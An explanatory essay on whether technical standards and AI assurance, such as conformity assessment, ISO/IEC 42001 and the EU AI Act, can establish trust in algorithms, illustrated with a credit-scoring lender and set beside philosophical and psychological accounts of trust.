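# Can technical standards establish trust in algorithms, and what does trust require beyond security?

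## What AI assurance is and who relies on it

AI assurance is the work of producing, checking and communicating evidence that an automated system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. Its products include test results, audit reports, declarations and certificates. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject, divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Here, "algorithm" means any automated system that makes or informs decisions, from a simple scoring rule to a large AI model.

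Assurance exists because people must make decisions about systems they cannot inspect. A bank that buys a credit-scoring product rarely sees the code, and an applicant the bank rejects sees even less. A certificate or audit report substitutes for an inspection that neither can carry out. How well it does so depends on what it covers and who wrote it.

### Accountants, product inspectors and IT auditors

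The UK government notes that the word "assurance" came from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management. Compact's *In algorithms we trust*, written from the audit profession's perspective, compares present unease about algorithms with the public distrust of company annual reports that led to financial auditing well over a century ago. Financial auditors look for misstatements large enough to change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts, a threshold the profession calls materiality, and do not promise that every figure is right. An investor needs more accuracy than a job seeker who skims the report before an interview. The article proposes applying the same reasoning to algorithms, so that a system advising on jail sentences gets heavier testing than one that recommends films.

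AI assurance took its language of requirements and conformity from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against standards, grew out of a short list of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. An inspector can check a toy for sharp edges by touch, and toys from the same production line are much alike. A lending algorithm is harder to assess because its results depend on who applies, and the vendor may retrain it a month later.

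The habit of examining controls, meaning the safeguards and procedures around a system, comes from IT audit. An article in Compact describes an intense debate, some decades ago, over whether external auditors could audit "around the computer". For algorithms, the article proposes that auditors examine how an organisation develops and monitors them, without judging how the algorithms work internally. This is a serious limitation, because an organisation can follow an orderly process and still produce a model that treats some applicants badly, and an auditor who doesn't examine the model may have trouble noticing.

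### What a standard is and who writes it

Assessors need something to check against, often a technical standard. ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, an introductory guide, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards let a bank card work almost anywhere in the world. A standard may specify a product or a test method. A management-system standard instead covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and corrects its mistakes, but does not specify how any given product must perform.

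An audit for bias may draw on several kinds of standard at once. In the UK government's example, a terminology standard helps the auditor settle what "bias" means, a measurement standard supplies the metrics, a governance standard covers the organisation's processes, and a performance requirement addresses how much bias is acceptable. A reader told only that an audit "followed a standard" therefore doesn't know which of these issues the auditor examined.

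ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a network of national standards bodies, with one member per country, and is independent of any government. Many AI standards carry the double name ISO/IEC because ISO runs a joint committee on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. The national members nominate the experts who write the drafts. A draft passes if two thirds of the responsible committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process takes about three years on average. Consensus here means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, which is weaker than unanimity. A standard therefore records what the parties could agree on, which may be less demanding than what experts know how to require. The parties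 come from industry, government, consumer groups, trade unions, universities and charities, as well as the testing and certification firms that may later sell checks against the standard.

Other bodies work differently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that writes its own standards, including P7003 on algorithmic bias. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, offers its AI framework as voluntary guidance. NIST's lexicon reproduces ISO/IEC's notes on conformity assessment, so it shares some of the international vocabulary. In Europe, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC write standards that can support European Union law.

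### Guidance, certifiable standards and law

Voluntary guidance, certifiable standards and law differ in what happens to an organisation that falls short. An organisation can adopt half of a voluntary framework such as NIST's, say that it follows the framework, and face no outside check. A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, contains requirements specific enough for an assessor to determine whether an organisation meets them. Adoption is voluntary, but an organisation that misses a requirement risks losing its certificate. A law such as the EU AI Act binds everyone within its scope, and regulators and courts can impose penalties. The World Trade Organization's definitions, reproduced in a handbook by ANSI (2022), the American national standards institute, similarly treat standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory.

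Lawmakers can give a standard legal effect. They can write it into a regulation, which makes it compulsory in that jurisdiction. They can also have authorities start from the assumption that anyone who meets a listed standard complies with the law, as the EU AI Act does. The Act, a 2024 regulation, places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that judge individuals' creditworthiness. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to draft a standard, reviews the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the procedure in the Commission's *General FAQ*, that reference gives providers who follow the standard a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers.

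The first standard to go through this procedure for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems for AI providers, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), describes a clearer route for providers to show that they satisfy one article of the Act, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging part of a wider set still in progress. This is a more modest change than the announcement's claim that "This standard changes everything" suggests. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 under development.

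The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its recitals cite late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect only in 2028. There is also some dispute about how openly the standards are drafted. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more transparent.

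### From a claim to a reader

A lender might use a software vendor's algorithm to approve or refuse 2,000 loan applicants a year, 1,000 from each of two groups, A and B. If the vendor says the algorithm makes the wrong decision for no more than 5% of applicants, the lender has no evidence yet beyond the vendor's claim.

Somebody has to supply a criterion before the claim can be checked. A wrong decision might mean approving a person who then defaults, refusing a person who would have repaid, or either. The criterion has to specify which meaning applies, over what period, and for which population of applicants. ISO/IEC call such a criterion a specified requirement, and auditors need it before they start so that they know what information to collect. The UK government similarly says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

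The assessor then gathers evidence, for example by running the algorithm on past applications, reading the documentation of the training data, and sampling recent decisions. A lender finds out which approved applicants default but never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the assessor has to estimate how often the algorithm wrongly refuses people.

The assessor then has to judge the evidence, which ISO/IEC separate into a review of whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, and a decision on whether it demonstrates that the system fulfils the requirement. An error rate of 4.8% on last year's applicants is below the 5% limit, but a careful assessor could still conclude that the evidence doesn't demonstrate this, because the sample was too small or this year's applicants are too different.

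The assessor issues a report or a formal statement of conformity if it finds that the system meets the requirement. The document applies only to a stated scope, such as one version of the software or one of the lender's products, and is not by itself a legal guarantee. The assessor can repeat its checks later, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the system stops meeting the requirement.

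Finally, a reader acts on the report. For example, the lender signs the contract, or a regulator decides to look elsewhere first. This step gets less attention than the others, but much can go wrong even when the assessor has made no mistake. The reader usually sees the assessor's statement but little of the reasoning behind it, and can easily assume the statement covers more than it does.

### Who does the checking

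An assessor's relationship to what it assesses matters as much as its method. ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessment on this basis. In first-party assessment, the vendor tests its own product and issues a declaration. In second-party assessment, the tester has a user's interest in the outcome, as the lender does when it tests the product before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest, and the statement it issues is called certification.

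An assessment by a hired outsider is not necessarily third-party. If a consultant carries out an internal audit on the vendor's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still class the work as first-party. In an example from the UK government's guide, a bank engages a consultancy to verify an updated model for mortgage applications. The guide describes the consultancy as a third-party provider whose involvement helps to ensure impartiality. That may be right, but whether the work is third-party under ISO/IEC's definitions depends partly on who set the scope and who could change the findings.

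Certificates are familiar from other fields. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, the former international forum for accreditation bodies, gives ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001 as the best-known examples. Despite the names, ISO does not certify anyone. An "ISO-certified" company holds a certificate from another body that checked the company against an ISO standard.

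Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, a third party's statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation applies to the certifier and is not a verdict on the lender's algorithm. In the United Kingdom, the government has appointed one body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, to accredit assessment bodies. Internationally, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) took over on 1 January from two older organisations, one for laboratories and one for certification bodies, and runs an arrangement under which its members recognise one another's accreditations.

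### What each stakeholder needs to know

Four stakeholders in the loan example might pick up the same report. Each has a different decision to make.

| Stakeholder | Decision | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Whether to buy the algorithm and keep using it | Does it predict repayment well enough among our own applicants, and can we use it lawfully? |
| Applicant | Whether to accept a refusal, correct the data or complain | Was the decision about me right, what was it based on, and who can change it? |
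| Regulator | Whether to investigate or intervene | Does the lender treat both groups lawfully, and who answers for harm? |
| Software vendor | What to promise and what to fix | Does the product perform as described when a customer follows the instructions? |

Assurance that answers one party's question can leave another's unanswered. Suppose the 5% claim is true and an independent body has confirmed it. Up to 100 of 2,000 applicants then get a wrong decision. If exactly 100 do, and groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, the errors might be split evenly, giving both groups an error rate of 5%, or there might be 10 in group A and 90 in group B, giving rates of 1% and 9%. The overall rate is 5% either way, so the vendor has kept its promise, and the lender may see no difference in its accounts. But the unequal rates could give the regulator grounds for an investigation.

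The applicant's position is harder still. Even if both groups' figures satisfy the regulator, a woman refused a loan cannot tell from them whether the lender made a mistake in her case. She needs an explanation of her own refusal, which is a different document from an audit report. Compact uses a refused bank loan as its example of a decision that European data-protection law entitles a person to have explained. The applicant is also remote from the process that produces the audit report. In the UK government's account, the audience for standards bodies is regulators and the organisations that develop or buy AI. People affected by the decisions are listed as an audience for regulators and accreditation bodies, but not for standards bodies.

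The vendor's question covers only the product. A product that works when customers follow the instructions can still fail at a lender that feeds it incomplete income data or ignores its warnings. To detect such failures, the lender would need evidence about its own practice.

The question of whether technical standards can establish trust in the lender's algorithm therefore has two parts. The first is whether assurance shows that the algorithm deserves trust, and if so, in what respect and for whom. The second is whether assurance leads people to trust it. The answers can differ, because applicants may never hear about a sound audit, and a certificate with a narrow scope may reassure all of them if it carries a familiar logo. The UK government uses the term "justified trust", which requires both a trustworthy system and effective communication to the people concerned. Tests and audits of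 the algorithm help show whether it deserves trust, but researchers have to study the people who read a certificate to find out whether it changes their minds and whether it should have.

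## What it means to trust an algorithm

Whether an algorithm deserves trust and whether people trust it both depend on what trust is. Most philosophers think that trusting something involves more than expecting it to work, but they disagree about what else it involves and whether software could ever be trusted in that sense. The dispute matters for assurance because each account of trust calls for different evidence, and test results that are sufficient under one account may be nearly irrelevant under another.

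### Trust, trustworthiness and tasks

Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A lender may trust a scoring algorithm to rank applicants by their chance of repaying, but not to spot forged payslips. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most philosophers treat this form as basic, although some object that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Adults, too, sometimes say they simply trust a company. A certificate supports trust only for a particular task, though its logo may encourage more general trust.

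The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out three conditions for A to trust B to do X: A has to be vulnerable to B, rely on B's competence to do X, and rely on B's willingness to do it. A loan applicant is vulnerable because she may be denied the loan if her score is wrong. Competence is also easy to apply to an algorithm, which predicts repayment well or badly. Willingness is harder to apply, because scoring software doesn't obviously want to do anything. Most of the argument about trusting algorithms concerns this condition.

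Reliance is less demanding than trust. Many philosophers follow Richard Holton in defining reliance on something as planning around the supposition that it will happen. A lender relies on its algorithm when it budgets for the default rate the algorithm predicts, even if it has doubts.

Trust is an attitude toward another party, and trustworthiness is a property of that party. Evidence of trustworthiness can be misleading. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, describe a person who trusts a system because of performance reports that turn out to be forged. Her trust is justified, since she had good evidence, but it isn't well-grounded, since the system isn't trustworthy. Someone who picks a trustworthy system by luck has well-grounded trust without justification. A sound certificate should make a lender's trust both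 justified and well-grounded, if the lender reads it correctly.

### Betrayal, interests and commitments

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier proposed distinguishing trust from mere reliance by which reaction is appropriate when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be disappointed, but she may well feel betrayed if a friend who promised to wake her doesn't bother. According to Baier, this is because she was relying on the friend's goodwill towards her, and not just on habit or fear.

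Goodwill seems too strong a requirement for trust, since people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. It isn't enough for trust either, because a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Broken trust may not always amount to betrayal. As *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, Baier actually wrote "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and most later writers dropped "or at least let down". An author who misses an agreed deadline lets a journal editor down but doesn't betray the editor. If the author instead sends the finished article to a rival journal, the editor may feel betrayed, because their arrangement depended on loyalty. By this reasoning, an applicant whom a lender carelessly misjudges can complain of a breach of trust without having to show betrayal.

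Russell Hardin, who wrote about trust in government as well as between individuals, explained trust through self-interest instead. On his account, A trusts B when A expects B to treat A's interests as part of B's own, typically because B wants their relationship to continue. A lender that hopes for repeat business has this reason to treat borrowers well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He serves enough of their interests to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would disagree if they knew his reason. A lender might similarly treat its customers well only so that it can keep selling their data, and an audit of its loan decisions would find nothing wrong.

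Katherine Hawley argues that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. If a worker regularly brings too much lunch and a colleague eats the leftovers, the colleague relies on the worker but has no grounds to feel betrayed on a day when nothing is left. She would have grounds if the two had arranged to share lunch. This account suits organisations well because it requires no view about their motives or feelings, and because a vendor that declares conformity with a standard has publicly committed itself to something definite.

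The weakness is that a party can avoid breaking commitments by making very few. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, imagine a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere. It breaks no commitments, but it isn't trustworthy. Likewise, a vendor could have a perfect record because its certificate covers only the easiest part of its product.

### Can an algorithm be an object of trust?

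Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting an algorithm. Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. A burglar who has watched a house for a month relies on its owner to leave at nine on Monday, while a patient trusts the doctor who has supported him through 15 years of illness. The burglar's prediction may be just as accurate as the patient's, so accuracy can't be what separates trust from reliance. AI systems have no goodwill, and no interests of their own that could include anyone else's. Hardin wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". AI systems also cannot bear obligations. If a diagnostic system misses an illness and the patient dies, people look to the designers, the doctor or the hospital for someone to blame.

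Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, similarly hold that trust, unlike reliance, is appropriate only for systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. On this view, some future AI system could qualify, but a credit-scoring model seems unlikely to.

In reply, Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, appeal to ordinary speech. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and a theory that implies they are all mistaken needs to explain why they talk this way. One explanation is that "trust" has two senses. The philosopher Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out as expected, from affective trust, which adds the expectation that the other party will act as expected because they ought to. People can trust a car in the predictive sense without being mistaken.

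Kelp and Simion also argue that AI now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors do, and that people's well-being will suffer if they don't trust it. That is a good reason to want patients to use the software, but it doesn't show that they would have more than predictive trust in it. Much of the disagreement with Hatherley therefore seems to be about the word "trust". The point about blame is substantive, because an apology from a scoring model is of no use to an applicant.

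Other writers define a less demanding kind of trust that suits machines. In 2021 the computer scientist Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed "contractual" trust, in which a person trusts an AI system when she believes that it will keep to a particular contract, such as a stated level of accuracy, and accepts being vulnerable if it doesn't. A requirement in a standard could serve as the contract, but whoever writes it may leave out what matters to the person at risk.

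Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an AI system's obligations from its functions. These include the function its designers intended and its etiological function, which is the beneficial effect that explains why systems of that kind continue to exist. If the designers of a cancer-detection system forget to include ordinary tumours, the system can work exactly as designed and still fail to meet its obligations, because such systems exist because they find tumours, and this function overrides the design. On this view, a vendor can't make a product trustworthy just by writing a specification that it meets.

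J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that YouTube's recommender system could do a perfect job of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as someone who promptly carries out a killing for the boss is a trustworthy gang member. Their reply is consistent, but it makes trustworthiness much less interesting to the people the system affects. For example, a scoring algorithm that maximises profit could perform its function perfectly while refusing small borrowers who would have repaid.

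Simion and Kelp do think that credit-scoring systems plausibly have a function-based obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender rejected them in order to improve their scores. But lenders buy these systems to avoid losses, and helping rejected applicants may have little to do with why the systems continue to exist. A duty to explain seems more likely to come from law or ordinary morality.

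If software lacks goodwill but the people around it may have some, perhaps we should place trust in the software and people together. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. In the loan example, these people include the vendor's developers, the managers who set the cut-off score and the staff who handle complaints. They can make commitments and answer for mistakes. Song's view is compatible with Hatherley's, which concerns trust between people and does not address trust in institutions.

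Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every component is reliable. In lending, a vendor may model past repayments faithfully and a lender may apply the scores identically to everyone, yet group B may still suffer 90 of the 100 wrong decisions. Somebody therefore has to examine the results of the whole system. Institutions can still be a proper object of trust, because applicants can reasonably expect a lender to look for such patterns, and a lender that never looks has let them down.

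For lending, it seems best to ask both whether the algorithm is reliable for a stated task and whether the organisations behind it deserve trust in the fuller sense. Good evidence of reliability doesn't settle the second question. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a health insurer that uses a scoring system to estimate people's future illnesses and raise their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may be right to distrust it, because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate risks. A lender's incentives are more mixed, because it loses business when it refuses good borrowers but may gain when a poor score justifies a higher interest rate.

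### Whether checking replaces trust

Trusting means accepting some vulnerability, and checking reduces vulnerability. Some philosophers conclude that the more A monitors B, the less A trusts B. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but secretly follows the car. If this is right, perfect assurance would make trust in an algorithm unnecessary rather than establish it.

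Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, cite the social scientist Diego Gambetta, who described agreements as "economizing on trust", meaning that they reduce how much people worry about trust without adequately replacing it. They also cite Hill and O'Hara's work on how legal rules can add to distrust, since people may infer that a party would behave badly without them. A lender that advertises its compliance with anti-discrimination rules might make some applicants wonder why it needed them.

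There are reasons to doubt that assurance displaces trust. In an influential psychological definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Philosophers also accept that a person can trust someone and still take precautions, as when a parent lends a teenager the car but buys extra insurance.

More importantly, the applicant doesn't do the checking herself. If she reads that an auditor has examined the algorithm, she has to rely on the auditor, and she may know even less about the auditor than about the lender. The auditor examined past decisions, and hers is a new one. Assurance therefore mostly shifts her trust from the lender to the auditor and narrows it. Instead of trusting the lender to treat her properly, she trusts that the auditor was competent and honest and that nothing important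 has changed since the audit. She gains from this only if the auditor is easier to judge than the lender.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, given to the trustworthy and withheld from the untrustworthy, rather than simply more trust. People can place trust well only if they have evidence they can judge for themselves. On this view, it hardly matters whether checking reduces trust in general, because an audit that leads applicants to trust a bad lender less has worked.

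O'Neill's standard is demanding, however. An audit report written for a lender's risk department is unlikely to meet it for an applicant who was refused a loan. Besides the reasons for the decision, she could probably use figures on how often the lender reverses a decision after a complaint.

### How people judge trustworthiness

Psychologists study what leads people to trust, whether or not that trust is justified. In the 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Baltes and colleagues call very influential, trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, and whether they act on their trust depends on the risk they perceive. A loan applicant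 might think the algorithm is highly able but the lender is not at all benevolent, and another accuracy test would then be unlikely to gain her trust.

John Lee and Katrina See adapted this work to automation in 2004 and described three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular system or situation. If an algorithm is right about 95% of applicants and a loan officer expects 95%, her trust is well calibrated. If its accuracy falls to 80% after retraining but her expectation drops only to 94%, her trust has low resolution. If she expects the same accuracy for self-employed applicants as for everyone else, when the algorithm is right about only 70% of them, her trust has low specificity.

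Too much trust can lead to misuse of a system, and too little can lead to disuse. A pass-or-fail certificate is a poor guide to how much trust a product deserves, because it looks the same whether the product passed barely or easily, and it may remain on display after the product changes.

In Nadine Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model (2025), people can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they judge it from cues. These might include an accuracy figure, a tidy website or a certification mark. Their judgement is accurate only if relevant cues are available and they notice them and interpret them correctly. In the loan example, the error rates for groups A and B are highly relevant to the applicant, but she may never see them. She may see a security logo on the application form, which has little to do with whether the lender will judge her fairly.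 Experiments on labels test whether such cues affect people's judgements.

Even an accurate measure of someone's trust doesn't show whether they use a system well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 empirical studies that used objective measures of how people rely on AI advice. They call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and argue that trust ratings cannot show whether people do this. Suppose an algorithm gives two loan officers the same 100 recommendations, to approve or refuse, of which 90 are correct. One officer accepts them all, so he gets 90 decisions right and over-relies on the algorithm 10 times. The other rejects 5 of the correct recommendations and 8 of the 10 incorrect ones, so she gets 93 right. She might well report less trust in the algorithm than he does, even though she makes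 better decisions.

### NIST's formula

In draft NIST report IR 8332, Stanton and Jensen tried to express a person's trust in an AI system as an equation. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason in its notice. The draft remains useful as an unusually explicit attempt to connect technical measurements with personal judgement.

The draft names nine technical characteristics, from accuracy to privacy. The person rates how much each matters in the situation, and dividing each rating by the total of all nine gives the characteristic's pertinence, *p*. Each characteristic also has a measured value, *m*, and the situation has a risk, *r*, from 1 (low) to 10 (high). Dividing *m* by *r* gives what the draft calls sufficiency. Perceived technical trustworthiness, *PTT*, is the sum of pertinence times sufficiency:

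*PTT* = *p*₁(*m*₁/*r*) + *p*₂(*m*₂/*r*) + … + *p*₉(*m*₉/*r*)

Suppose a loan applicant cares most about accuracy, objectivity, explanation and accountability. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Characteristic | Her rating | Pertinence (*p*) | Measured value (*m*) | *p* × *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.190 |
| Objectivity | 10 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.160 |
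| Explainability | 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.040 |
| Accountability | 10 | 0.20 | 30% | 0.060 |
| Privacy | 4 | 0.08 | 90% | 0.072 |
| Security | 3 | 0.06 | 90% | 0.054 |
| Reliability | 1 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |
| Resiliency | 1 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |
| Safety | 1 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |
| Total | 50 | 1.00 | | 0.630 |

If she puts the risk at 7, *PTT* is 0.63 ÷ 7 = 0.09. The draft then multiplies this by a user experience score to get the perceived trustworthiness of the whole system. A score of 0.8 gives 0.072. Multiplying again by her general readiness to trust AI, say 0.5, gives overall trust of 0.036.

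Raising the measured value for explainability from 20% to 90% would raise *PTT* from 0.09 to 0.11. Raising security from 90% to 100% would add less than 0.001, because this applicant gives security little weight. The formula sensibly reflects that the same measurements can lead different people to different levels of trust.

It also has serious faults. Stanton and Jensen treat the result as a probability for illustration and warn against reading it literally, but even a perfect system can't score above 1/*r*. The maximum is about 0.14 at a risk of 7 and 0.1 at a risk of 10, so scores are comparable only between situations of equal risk.

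Because the formula adds the characteristics, strength in one can also make up for the absence of another. In the draft's medical example, a doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, and the diagnostic system has a measured value of zero for it. Calculating the result across all nine characteristics still gives about 0.074, nearly three quarters of the maximum at that risk. A doctor who must take full responsibility for the diagnosis might reasonably refuse to use the system. The formula also uses measured values, although an applicant usually has only cues.

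NIST has since turned to questionnaires. Its *Human-Centered SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence") describes an online study that tested existing scales for trust in automation on federal employees and members of the public. The scales mostly behaved as trust theory predicts, but the participants only imagined using AI systems. NIST describes the earlier trust project as foundational for this research.

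### What each account would count as evidence

The accounts would call for quite different evidence about the loan algorithm, and a standard could help with some of it.

| Account | Evidence needed | Could a standard supply it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Baier: goodwill | The lender cares about applicants beyond what profit requires | Hardly. It can require good conduct but not goodwill |
| Hardin: shared interests | The lender gains by serving applicants' interests, including those they can't see it neglect | Partly, by requiring disclosure of incentives and conflicts of interest |
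| Hawley: commitment | The lender and vendor have made definite commitments and kept them | Largely, through written requirements and records, though they may commit to too little |
| Hatherley: reliance only | The algorithm is accurate and stable for these applicants | Largely, through test methods and thresholds |
| Jacovi and colleagues: contract | The algorithm meets each term of a stated contract | Largely, though someone still has to choose the right terms |
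| Simion and Kelp: function | The algorithm does what systems of its kind exist to do | Partly, through tests in real use, but people may dispute the function |
| Song: network | The technology is reliable and the people around it are trustworthy | Partly, through checks on the technology, roles and procedures |
| O'Neill: well-placed trust | Applicants have evidence that they can judge for themselves | Partly, by requiring clear reasons and usable figures |
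| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Applicants can see ability, benevolence and integrity | Ability largely, integrity partly, benevolence hardly |
| Lee and See: calibration | People's trust follows changes in what the algorithm can do | Partly, by requiring updated results, but only studies of people can show the effect |
| Trustworthiness Assessment Model | Relevant cues reach people, who notice and understand them | Partly, by requiring publication, but it can't make people notice |
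| Stanton and Jensen: formula | Measured values, plus each person's own weights and sense of risk | The measurements, but not the weights |

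## What the ISO and NIST documents require

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include anyone a decision can affect, such as a refused loan applicant. The report defines trust as a stakeholder's degree of confidence that a system will behave as intended. This is close to what Faulkner calls predictive trust, and it doesn't specify whose intentions matter. If a vendor intends its algorithm to maximise profit, an applicant who is sure it will trusts it in this sense, even if she expects it to treat her badly.

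The definition of trustworthiness is more demanding, but it gives no guidance on what to do when expectations conflict. For example, a lender expects few defaults, while an applicant with an unusual work history expects somebody to consider her case properly. TR 24028 gives twelve examples of characteristics of trustworthiness, including reliability, security, transparency and usability. Fairness isn't one of them, although the list is open-ended and the report discusses bias elsewhere. Accountability is on the list, but ISO/IEC define it as being able to trace an action to a particular entity. A log showing which manager approved the cut-off score would meet that definition, even if the manager never had to answer for the decision. The report also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it can't help anyone decide whether an algorithm is trustworthy enough.

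### Which document covers what

The main ISO/IEC documents on trustworthy AI cover different subjects, so a company that cites one may have done nothing about what the others cover.

| Document | Subject | Role in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| TS 5723 and TR 24028 | Vocabulary and overview | Define the terms that the lender and its assessors use |
| 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Sets requirements that a certifier can check at the lender or the vendor |
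| 23894 | Managing AI risks | Gives guidance on finding and treating risks |
| 42005 | Assessing effects on people and society | Gives guidance on studying what the algorithm does to applicants |
| 42006 | Certifiers that audit against 42001 | Sets requirements for the certifier |
| 42119 series | Testing AI systems | Helps testers to examine the algorithm itself |

Of these, only ISO/IEC 42001 can lead to a certificate for the lender. Its requirements include just one other document, a vocabulary, and it mentions 23894 in notes as guidance. A lender can therefore obtain the certificate without following 23894 or 42005 or using any test from the 42119 series, though its auditors must know the guidance on risk and impact. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) observes that governance frameworks of this kind typically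 don't prescribe a common set of metrics.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a lender would meet it

ISO/IEC 42001, published as *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. A lender that wants a certificate first determines its role, in this case a customer using a vendor's product. It then identifies the interested parties and their requirements, and decides which of those requirements its management system will address. It might recognise that applicants want explanations and still decide not to address this through the management system.

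The lender also chooses what the certificate covers. If it uses AI for mortgages, personal loans and a customer-service chatbot, it could apply for a certificate that covers only the chatbot. The standard requires the lender to consider its circumstances and interested parties' requirements when it sets this scope, and to document the scope.

Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, which must commit the lender to meet applicable requirements and keep improving the management system. They must also assign responsibility for conformity and reporting. The policy must be available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives the lender considerable discretion over whether applicants see it.

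The lender next chooses its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It must then analyse what could go wrong for itself, for individuals and for society, estimate how likely each problem is where it can, and compare the results with its criteria. The method has to give consistent and comparable results when the lender repeats it.

Suppose the algorithm makes the wrong decision for 1% of group A and 9% of group B, as in the earlier example. One lender accepts the risk because its criterion is an overall error rate of no more than 5%, while another has to act because it allows a gap of at most two percentage points between groups. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001. The first lender may be breaking discrimination law. A good auditor might ask about this, since the lender's policy commits it to meeting legal requirements, but the standard contains no figure for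 the auditor to cite.

The AI system impact assessment is the part of the standard that helps applicants most. The lender must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must consider the social setting and the applicable jurisdictions, document the result, and use it in the risk assessment. A conscientious lender would have to ask what happens to people in group B who can't get credit elsewhere.

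However, the standard gives an applicant no right to read the assessment. It provides only that the organisation "can" make the result available to interested parties where appropriate. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility.

After assessing the risks, the lender decides which controls it needs to treat them. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a monthly comparison of error rates or a rule that a loan officer must review certain refusals. To catch omissions, the lender has to compare its choices with Annex A, a reference list of controls whose topics include policies, responsibilities, impact assessment, data, and information for interested parties. The lender doesn't have to adopt every control on the list,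 and it can add its own.

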